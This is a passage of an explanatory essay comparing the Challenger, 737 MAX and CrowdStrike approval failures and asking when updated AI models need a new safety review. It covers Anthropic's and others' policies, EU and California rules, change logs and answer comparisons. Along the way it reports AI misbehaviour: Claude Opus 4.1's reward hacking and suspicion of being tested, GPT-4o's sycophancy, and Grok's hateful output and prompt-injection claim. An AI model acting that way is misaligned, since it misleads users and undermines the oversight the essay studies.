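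### Was it the schedule?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the shuttle programme was under heavy schedule pressure. NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, but was struggling with the nine it flew in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986. Some contract staff at Kennedy Space Center were working 72 hours a week or more. The Commission found that fatigue had contributed to a dangerous loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle three weeks before the accident, minutes before that shuttle's planned lift-off.

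The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She argued that managers had followed NASA's procedures rather than knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. For years, engineers and managers had found damage to the seals, analysed it and decided each time that it was acceptable. By 1986, they were used to approving flights with damaged seals, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

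The Commission's own evidence supports much of this account. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one by 0.053 inches, but NASA kept flying. Thiokol later calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches and showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of less than 6%. In 1985 inspectors found a ring in another type of joint that had lost 0.171 inches and had probably never sealed.

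That discovery led Mulloy to impose a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stop flights until NASA had dealt with the problem. He waived it for six flights in a row and, by his own account, for Challenger's as well. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. The Thiokol engineer who drafted the request told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on January 23, five days before the launch. Mulloy said closing it was an error.

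The warnings also lost detail as they moved up the organisation. After a cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature as a concern. By the time it reached NASA's most senior launch review, it was a single page that didn't mention temperature. Senior officials did get a detailed briefing on seal damage in August 1985, but it concluded that flying was safe. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions.

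If Vaughan is right, a more relaxed schedule would not have been enough to prevent the Challenger accident. NASA first accepted damaged seals in 1981, when it flew only two missions. It had also just postponed Challenger's launch because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to delay for a reason they recognised. But I don't think this rules out schedule pressure as a cause. In 1983, less than a week before a flight, NASA waived its requirement that this seal have a backup. Two officials said it did so to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed the waiver denied this. Schedule pressure probably affected both what people learned to accept over several years and how hard they argued the night before the launch.

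### What NASA changed

NASA redesigned the booster joints, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and no joint failed on the next 110 shuttle flights. It also set up a safety office at headquarters. The Commission had told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, and NASA reported in *Implementation of the Recommendations* that it had reduced the number of shuttle launches the country needed.

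The physical repair could be tested, and it worked, but the organisational changes didn't hold up as well. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia at launch, and the orbiter broke up on its return, killing seven more people. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers who wanted pictures of the damage again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, despite a presidential inquiry and seventeen years of reform.

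### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

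Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was at a steep angle to the airflow and under a high g-force. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS. If the pilots didn't correct the first activation, a second could bring the total movement to 5 degrees, more than eight times the movement in the original design.

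A change impact analysis should have flagged every safety claim that relied on the old limit. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA a new safety assessment because it considered the low-speed version no more dangerous than the extreme case it had already analysed. A given tail movement does have a stronger effect at high speed, but Boeing's argument treated the tail movement as the only danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS activation without simulating the sensor failure that could cause one. In a real failure, the pilots would also have to deal with several alarms at once.

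An international panel set up by the FAA concluded that the certification documents for the Boeing 737 MAX hadn't evaluated its anti-stall system, MCAS, "as a complete and integrated function" (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019, as reported in Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). Reviewers could therefore approve each document without seeing how the function as a whole had changed.

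### Who knew about the change

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger tail movement, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they didn't. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

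Airline pilots knew even less, because the FAA had let Boeing leave MCAS out of their manual. The FAA training officials who made that decision did not understand how the function had changed. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes congressional investigators who said that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots.

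The gaps were harder to spot because Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. AIN (2019) reported that the international panel found the FAA had only limited involvement in the work on MCAS and didn't know enough about it to judge Boeing's proposals. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* adds that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft.

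Boeing had commercial reasons to present the MAX as a small change. It was the 12th version derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and airlines wanted pilots to move to it without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed. A new function that had to be explained to pilots could have triggered the discount.

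JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the main factors in the committee's final report. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. The panel separately found undue pressure and poor communication, so the central criticisms are hard to dismiss as partisan. But its findings don't show that a particular deadline caused the missing assessment. The design changed in 2016 and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, so Boeing had months to update the documents.

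### The 2020 certification law

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. An independent team of experts evaluated the redesign, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions respond directly to what went wrong with MCAS:

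- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that act on safety-critical functions without a pilot's command, and about later design changes that would materially alter what they submitted.
- The FAA must set milestones during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as new or unusual.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law provides penalties for managers who interfere with them.
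- An independent panel must review how manufacturers use delegated authority and how they handle safety.

The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. It also found that managers could still affect the pay of the unit's employees and their ranking for furloughs, even though the law had changed formal reporting lines.

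A panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight a month earlier because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts. This was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about whether the certification reforms work. Because design failures as serious as MCAS are rare, it may take many years and several new aircraft to find out.

### CrowdStrike's fast lane

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a small update, and Windows computers around the world crashed and failed to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

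CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, and many chose to stay a version behind. The other kind, "Rapid Response Content", was data the installed program used to detect suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once, because attackers change their methods quickly and the data contained no new program code.

CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published in August 2024, explains how harmless-looking data crashed the program. In February the company had added a template for detecting a new type of attack. The template defined 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In tests and in the first few updates, the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard, meaning that any value would do, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July 19 updates required a specific value for that input, so the program tried to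 read it, went past the end of its list and crashed.

An automated validator passed the update because it was built on the same mistaken assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs. CrowdStrike also relied on its March tests of the template and on earlier updates that had worked, but none of these had used the 21st input. Installing the update on a few ordinary Windows machines would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

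CrowdStrike had designed this whole category of update to ship quickly. Its account doesn't describe a launch deadline or suggest that anyone rushed this particular update. Rollback works much less well when the fault disables the machines that need the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

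### What staged release would have changed

CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch, made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests that didn't use wildcards. It also introduced staged releases for Rapid Response Content, gave customers more control over when they received it, and hired two outside firms to review its code and quality process.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A first stage of 0.1% would have cut the number to 8,500. Releasing in stages does make the other machines wait for protection against a new attack. An hour's wait seems well worth it for most updates, but a company might reasonably shorten it during a fast-moving attack.

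Little public evidence shows how well the reforms have worked. A period without another outage wouldn't show that they work, because CrowdStrike had sent out content updates for years before the one that caused the outage. A count of the faulty updates the company stopped at each stage would be more useful.

### Would more time have helped?

Each organisation approved something based on evidence that didn't cover what it was about to do. But the failures happened in different ways, and extra review time would have helped some of the organisations more than others.

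| Case | How the approval failed | What extra time could have done | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers had to prove danger, so inconclusive data favoured launching | Allowed a better analysis or warmer weather, but left the faulty joint in place | Require evidence of safety before leaving tested conditions |
| 737 MAX | The design changed and its safety assessment didn't keep up | Little, unless someone reopened the assessment | Link each safety claim to the design limits it assumes |
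| CrowdStrike | A category of change presumed harmless skipped staged release | Little, if the extra time went into the same checks | Test on real machines and release in stages |

AI companies could repeat any of these failures. A system prompt edit resembles CrowdStrike's content update because it is quick to send and easy to assume is harmless. A safety assessment can become outdated if a company gives a model new tools after testing it. Testers may also sense that something is wrong but be unable to prove it before launch, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

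Staged release suits faults that show up quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. A few weeks of limited service would probably have revealed nothing about MCAS, because the 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before the first crash. A company has to find rare, severe failures through analysis or deliberate tests, because waiting for users to encounter them could kill people.

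## When must an updated AI model be reviewed again?

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS went out of date because the company changed the design without reopening the assessment. AI companies change their products far more often than Boeing does, so they need to decide in advance which updates require a new safety review. A condition that requires a new review is called a trigger, and a useful one specifies what to measure, which earlier version to compare the update with, and what the company must do next.

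### Anthropic's old rule and Claude Opus 4.1

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to run a comprehensive assessment whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives two conditions, either of which was enough:

- The model was notably more capable on automated tests in areas relevant to severe risks, which Anthropic defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods).
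- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

Anthropic counted both from the last comprehensive assessment, so small updates would eventually add up and trigger a new one. If three models in a row after that assessment each had 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would pass the fourfold threshold (1.6³ ≈ 4.1).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. It judged that the new model met neither condition, so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests anyway, some only in English, and the two models performed similarly on most of them. Opus 4.1 was better at resisting misuse. It gave harmless responses to 98.76% of clearly prohibited requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, which cut harmful responses by more than half. An automated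 auditor also held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, and Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often.

But Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, which means technically meeting a task's requirements without doing the task, such as by writing code that just prints the expected answer. Anthropic thought the model might be somewhat more likely to do this in real use. It also saw a possible slight increase in signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

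Neither change could have triggered a review, because the rule was based on capability. Under this policy, an update that made a model behave worse without making it more capable could have gone up to six months without a comprehensive assessment. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is an example. Anthropic's voluntary tests partly filled this gap, but its alignment tests focused on unexpectedly large shifts, and a model can also get worse through a series of small ones.

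The six-month interval was originally three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, and Anthropic says the delay gave its teams time to improve the tests. It then doubled the interval to avoid rushed work. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This isn't neutral evidence, because Anthropic was explaining why it had loosened its own rule, but it is plausible that requiring reviews too often can make them less thorough.

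### What Anthropic requires now

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report.

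Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis of a single model when it publicly deploys one that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose severe risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish, and the model can stay in use during that time.

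The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so outsiders can't check Anthropic's decision as they could, at least in principle, with a fourfold increase. Anthropic also used to compare a new model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, but now it can compare it with a model covered by any public analysis of the relevant risks, including one in a system card. Anthropic could therefore release a series of models, each a little more capable than the last and each with a short analysis, without ever having to publish a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every public model.

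The rule for changes to safeguards is looser. If a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it, generally in the next Risk Report. Anthropic could therefore weaken a classifier without any prior review and disclose the change months later. A change made the day after one report's coverage date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, because the current report can take up to 30 days to come out and the next one can follow six months later.

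Anthropic can also change the thresholds between reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A reader comparing two reports has to check whether the model, the threshold, or both changed.

The research organisation GovAI, in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of dropping a rule the company would have broken anyway, but Anthropic had met the old testing schedule to within three days.

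### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Giving a model a powerful new tool could therefore require a review even if the weights stayed the same. Another example is an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI can't detect such a gain without testing, so this trigger works only if every update gets at least a quick test.

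In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. By September 2025 the company had dropped those numbers and instead promised a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Like Anthropic's old rule, this policy would miss an update that only made a model more flattering or more likely to deceive.

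Most companies don't clearly specify how often they will evaluate their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, including how clearly each specified the frequency of its evaluations. Seven companies scored 10% or less on that criterion. Anthropic scored 100% for its old rule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for a promise to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

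Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies and couldn't tell whether the companies followed them. Within three months of the study, Anthropic had replaced the rule that earned the top score.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks. The Act doesn't specify which updates need a new evaluation.

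The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. Possible grounds include further training, access to new tools and serious incidents. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing it. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

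The best current trigger for another review is a change that undermines the company's reasons for approving the model. If a company argued that a model was safe because a classifier blocked questions about weapons, weakening that classifier would undermine the argument, even if the model were no more capable. OpenAI now records the conditions that would invalidate a decision, and it could use that record to identify such changes.

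The code also allows lighter treatment for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, their developers don't need independent outside evaluators. But the earlier model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was already on the market when the code came out. This stops a company from approving a chain of models by comparing each one with a previous model that got only a light review.

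Abraham and Bucknall (2026) object in *Silent Updates* that EU rules rely on terms such as "material" without clear behavioural thresholds, and that the duties apply mainly to the model, while many changes happen in the system around it. The code's references to tools and use answer part of this objection, but a company still decides for itself whether a new system prompt is a material change. The European Commission gives one numerical threshold, which applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. They generally take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a system prompt uses no training compute, so it cannot reach that threshold.

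California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

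Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to show that a company with a vague definition had violated its framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague. The law refers to versions of a model, so an edit to a system prompt or a separate classifier probably doesn't count unless the company chooses to include it. The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out, but lets each developer decide in its framework when to carry them out.

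New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so developers covered by it will probably face the same uncertainty about which modifications are substantial and whether changes outside the weights count.

Dario Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would extend the law to an earlier stage. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That would address METR's concern about danger before release, but it leaves open how much an update must change the model before the result counts as new. Mathur also reports that Anthropic is assessing the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. A review triggered by such an advance can catch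 a risky change before the company has a finished model to test.

### Three triggers in place of "material change"

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague legal terms with three triggers that have different consequences.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Fully evaluate the model again |
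| Behavioural drift | A large enough change in answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Update the model's documentation |
| Component change | An edit to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget for answers, or tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

To measure drift, a tester could send the same few thousand prompts to the old and new versions and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the two sets of embeddings differ by more than a calibrated amount, the model has drifted. A simpler check is to measure how often the model follows a required output format. Either method can detect a change in behaviour without anyone having to predict what it would be. But comparing embeddings doesn't show whether the new answers are worse,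 so that still requires a person or another test.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the company knows when it has edited a system prompt and doesn't need to measure anything. It also covers changes that California's law probably misses. The trigger doesn't delay an urgent repair to a classifier, because the company discloses the change within a set period instead of waiting for approval.

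The consequences of a trigger don't always match the danger, though. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o mainly changed the weights, so most of it would have fallen outside the component trigger. The updated model was more flattering, but there is no sign that it had a new dangerous capability, and flattery might not have affected refusals. The drift trigger would have been the most likely to catch the update, because the tone of many answers changed, but it would only have required OpenAI to update its documentation. The proposal would be better if it required someone to investigate the cause of a large drift before the update reached most users.

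Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count and how much drift is too much. They acknowledge that companies could game any threshold by keeping a model's behaviour stable on the reference prompts while it changed elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Rotating tests makes it harder to compare versions over time, so a company would need to keep the last fully reviewed version and run it on each new set of tests.

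### How five small updates add up

A company can also avoid a full review, deliberately or not, by making a large change in small steps. Suppose it measures harm as the percentage of test prompts that get a harmful answer, and requires a full review if an update raises this percentage by more than 5 points. If it releases five updates that each add 3 points, and compares each version only with the previous one, none triggers a full review, even though the total increase is 15 points.

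The company could instead compare each update with the last fully reviewed version. Similarly, the FDA tells device makers to compare each change with the last version it cleared. The table assumes that reviewers approve every update they examine.

| Update | Change from previous version | Change from last fully reviewed version | Full review? | Total change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | No | +3 |
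| 2 | +3 | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 | No | +9 |
| 4 | +3 | +6 | Yes | +12 |
| 5 | +3 | +3 | No | +15 |

The second update now triggers a review, but once reviewers approve it, later updates are compared with that version. If they approve the fourth update too, the model still ends up 15 points worse, although reviewers had two chances to stop the decline. A company that wants to prevent this also needs a fixed limit, such as a maximum harm score. Anthropic has a similar limit for one safeguard, the classifiers it built to resist jailbreaks. It promises that every later version will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

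Measurement error makes the trigger less reliable than the table suggests. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and the company tests each version on 1,000 independent prompts. By the second update the true rate has risen 6 points, to 16%, but the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The company would have about a one in four chance of measuring a rise of less than 5 points and skipping the review. It would almost certainly catch the problem at the third update, when the true rise is 9 points. Companies that want to catch a 5-point rise reliably should set the trigger lower, for instance at 3 points, and accept some unnecessary reviews.

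An overall score can also hide a problem, so each serious harm needs its own limit. Opus 4.1 refused harmful requests more reliably than Opus 4 but did worse on some reward-hacking tests, and an average of the two results could have shown an improvement.

### Broad or narrow triggers

A broad trigger sends many updates to full review, and it is easy to underestimate how much staff time that takes. Suppose a company makes 500 updates a year to its model, prompts, classifiers and tools, and a full review takes 200 hours of staff time. Reviewing every update would take 100,000 hours a year, or more than 55 people working full time. The company would probably hire fewer people and rush each review, as the software company studied by He and colleagues did when its output tripled.

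A narrow trigger that selects only the five biggest model upgrades requires just 1,000 hours of review. But it would miss a prompt edit like the one that lowered Claude Code's test scores, or a data update like CrowdStrike's. People tend to assume that small changes like these are harmless, and a narrow trigger makes that assumption part of the review policy.

Companies can avoid much of this trade-off by having different triggers lead to different levels of review, as Abraham and Bucknall propose. The company in the example could spend 15 minutes logging each of its 500 updates, 10 hours testing each of the 100 most likely to affect behaviour, and 200 hours fully reviewing each of 15. That adds up to 4,125 hours, a little more than two people work in a year. These figures are invented, and real reviews vary a lot, but this approach would save a lot of time under most plausible assumptions.

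Some changes, such as a new reward signal or the removal of a safeguard that the last approval relied on, should go straight to full review whatever the quick tests show. A company should also set a date for the next full review in case nothing triggers one sooner. Six months is a reasonable starting point because Microsoft and the EU code both use it, though nobody has shown that it is better than four months or eight.

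The company in the example would still log 400 updates a year without testing them. A log entry is of little use if it reads "minor prompt changes" when the edit removed an instruction about suicide.

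## How can reviewers be shown the changes that matter for safety?

A log of updates helps reviewers only if it includes every change and describes what each one does. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with both in 2025, when two changes to the instructions for its chatbot Grok got past its checks within eight weeks.

### Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. Grok then started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit bypassed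 it. xAI didn't name the person, publish the edit or explain how it got past review.

It was the second such case that year. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. These edits can be well meant. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a deleted post in which xAI's Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt because they thought it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it.

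After the May incident, xAI promised to:

- add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review
- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change
- set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed

The next failure came from a code change. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the conversation engaging. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers then found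 the harmful lines through ablation, removing parts of a system to see what each one does.

A strict rule against unreviewed prompt edits might not have stopped the July update, because the engineers were editing code. A reviewer could have read and approved that code without realising that it changed Grok's instructions. Comparing the full text sent to the model before and after the update would have exposed the old instructions.

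xAI published its prompts, but Willison found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the published history. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

### Did xAI's controls last?

xAI published its prompts for a while. Willison (2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought, and that xAI shared the corrected prompts on GitHub. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described xAI as regularly releasing its full prompts.

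xAI then seems to have stopped publishing Grok's prompts. In September 2026, its GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the prompt collection had last been updated on November 18, 2025. Grok's prompts probably changed during those ten months. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products.

It is unclear whether the mandatory review and the monitoring team lasted. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary of reporting by The Verge, quotes a former employee who called safety a dead area at xAI in February 2026. The account is second-hand and doesn't mention prompt review.

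Grok had another public failure in August 2026, when it falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok's explanation was prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as instructions. A chatbot's explanation of its own fault is weak evidence. But if it was right, the failure could have happened without any change by xAI, and in that case a review of changes would not have caught it.

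### A list with flags and owners

The simplest aid is a list of the changes. Each entry describes what the change does, which layer it affects, how to undo it and whether it could affect safety, and names an owner who can answer questions during the review. Owners should also have to give a reason when they mark a change as harmless, because "no effect on safety" is easy to write without thinking.

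The list catches changes that an owner recognises as risky, but not those the owner misunderstands, and someone who bypasses review probably won't add an entry. A company can find missing entries by comparing the list with an automatic record of every difference between the old and new systems. That comparison would have shown the May edit to Grok as an unlisted difference.

Owners also have a reason not to flag a change, since flagged changes take longer to approve. One remedy is to let anyone add a flag but only a safety reviewer remove it, and to treat "don't know" as a flag. That will produce more flags, and if owners flag nine changes out of ten, reviewers will have almost as many to examine as they would without flags. Someone therefore has to check how often flagged changes turn out to matter for safety.

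The order of the list may matter too, since Fregnan and colleagues found that code reviewers commented less on files near the bottom. So flagged changes should come first, though the effect may be smaller for a ten-line list than for a long set of files.

### Tracing a change to a safety case

Reviewers can use flags to see which changes to examine and a change impact analysis to see what to look for in them. The analysis works best when the company has a safety case that states the assumptions behind each claim.

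Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't give people serious help with biological weapons. The claim assumes that a classifier reads every message and that it blocks at least 95% of test attacks. An engineer then lets users send voice recordings, which the classifier can't read. The first assumption is now false, but the old tests still pass because they include only written attacks. The analysis should give the reviewer the claim, the false assumption, the proposed fix (transcribing recordings for the classifier) and results from a new set of spoken attacks.

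This method misses anything that the safety case leaves out. If a company had never written a claim about flattery, it would have no such claim to link a new reward signal to. Links between claims and changes also go out of date, as Boeing's safety assessment did when MCAS changed.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a July survey of research on robots, recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, including fine-tuning, new tools, new kinds of users and updates to software that the system depends on. It also recommends against deploying an update merely because it improves average benchmark performance. The survey doesn't measure whether following these recommendations reduces the harm robots cause.

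In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs. Such a case has to rely on forecasts, but it could still help reviewers later if it stated what the developers expected. If an early snapshot of the model were much better at hacking than the safety case assumed, the company would have a clear reason to reopen the case before training finished.

### Comparing old and new answers

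Some changes have effects that nobody can predict from a description. Testers can look for these effects by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions and giving reviewers the pairs of answers that differ most.

Pairing the two versions' answers to each prompt also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the old version gives 30 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, and the new one gives 40 to the same prompts. If testers treat these as two separate samples, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 22% of the time. Now suppose a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that the new version fails on 12 prompts the old one handled safely and fixes 2. If the update made no difference, a split at least that uneven would appear only about 1.3% of the time. Reviewers can also read those 12 answers in a few minutes, though testers should rerun the prompts first, because a model can answer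 the same prompt differently each time.

An average can hide this kind of movement completely. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes two measures that reviewers should see together. If δᵢ is the change in the score on item *i*, and there are *N* items, then:

- net change = (1/*N*) Σ δᵢ
- item instability = (1/*N*) Σ |δᵢ|

If half the items improve by 0.20 and half get worse by 0.20, the net change is zero but the instability is 0.20. This happens in real data. In a study Reynolds cites, Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared models' scores with and without it. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change, ignoring direction, was 0.0068, while the median instability was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The comparisons share models and questions, and the researchers changed the prompts rather than the models, so the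 ratio may differ for model updates.

Neither net change nor instability detects a failure that both versions share. If both versions give dangerous answers to the same ten prompts, both measures are zero on those prompts. Reviewers therefore also need the new version's failure rate on the most serious questions.

A fixed set of prompts lets a company compare many versions over time, but it tests only for problems its writers anticipated. New prompts can target the changes in the current update, and testers should also run them on the old version to see whether a fault is new. A fixed set of single questions might well have missed the July Grok fault, because the bot was echoing hateful posts from earlier in the same thread. Someone who had seen the instruction to reflect a post's tone would probably have thought to test it on a hostile thread.

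### Comparing what happens inside the model

Two versions of a model can give the same answer for different reasons. Researchers with access to the weights can compare the versions' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, and try to match patterns in them to recognisable concepts. A reviewer would then get a list of concepts that had become more or less active in the new version, with examples of the text that triggers them.

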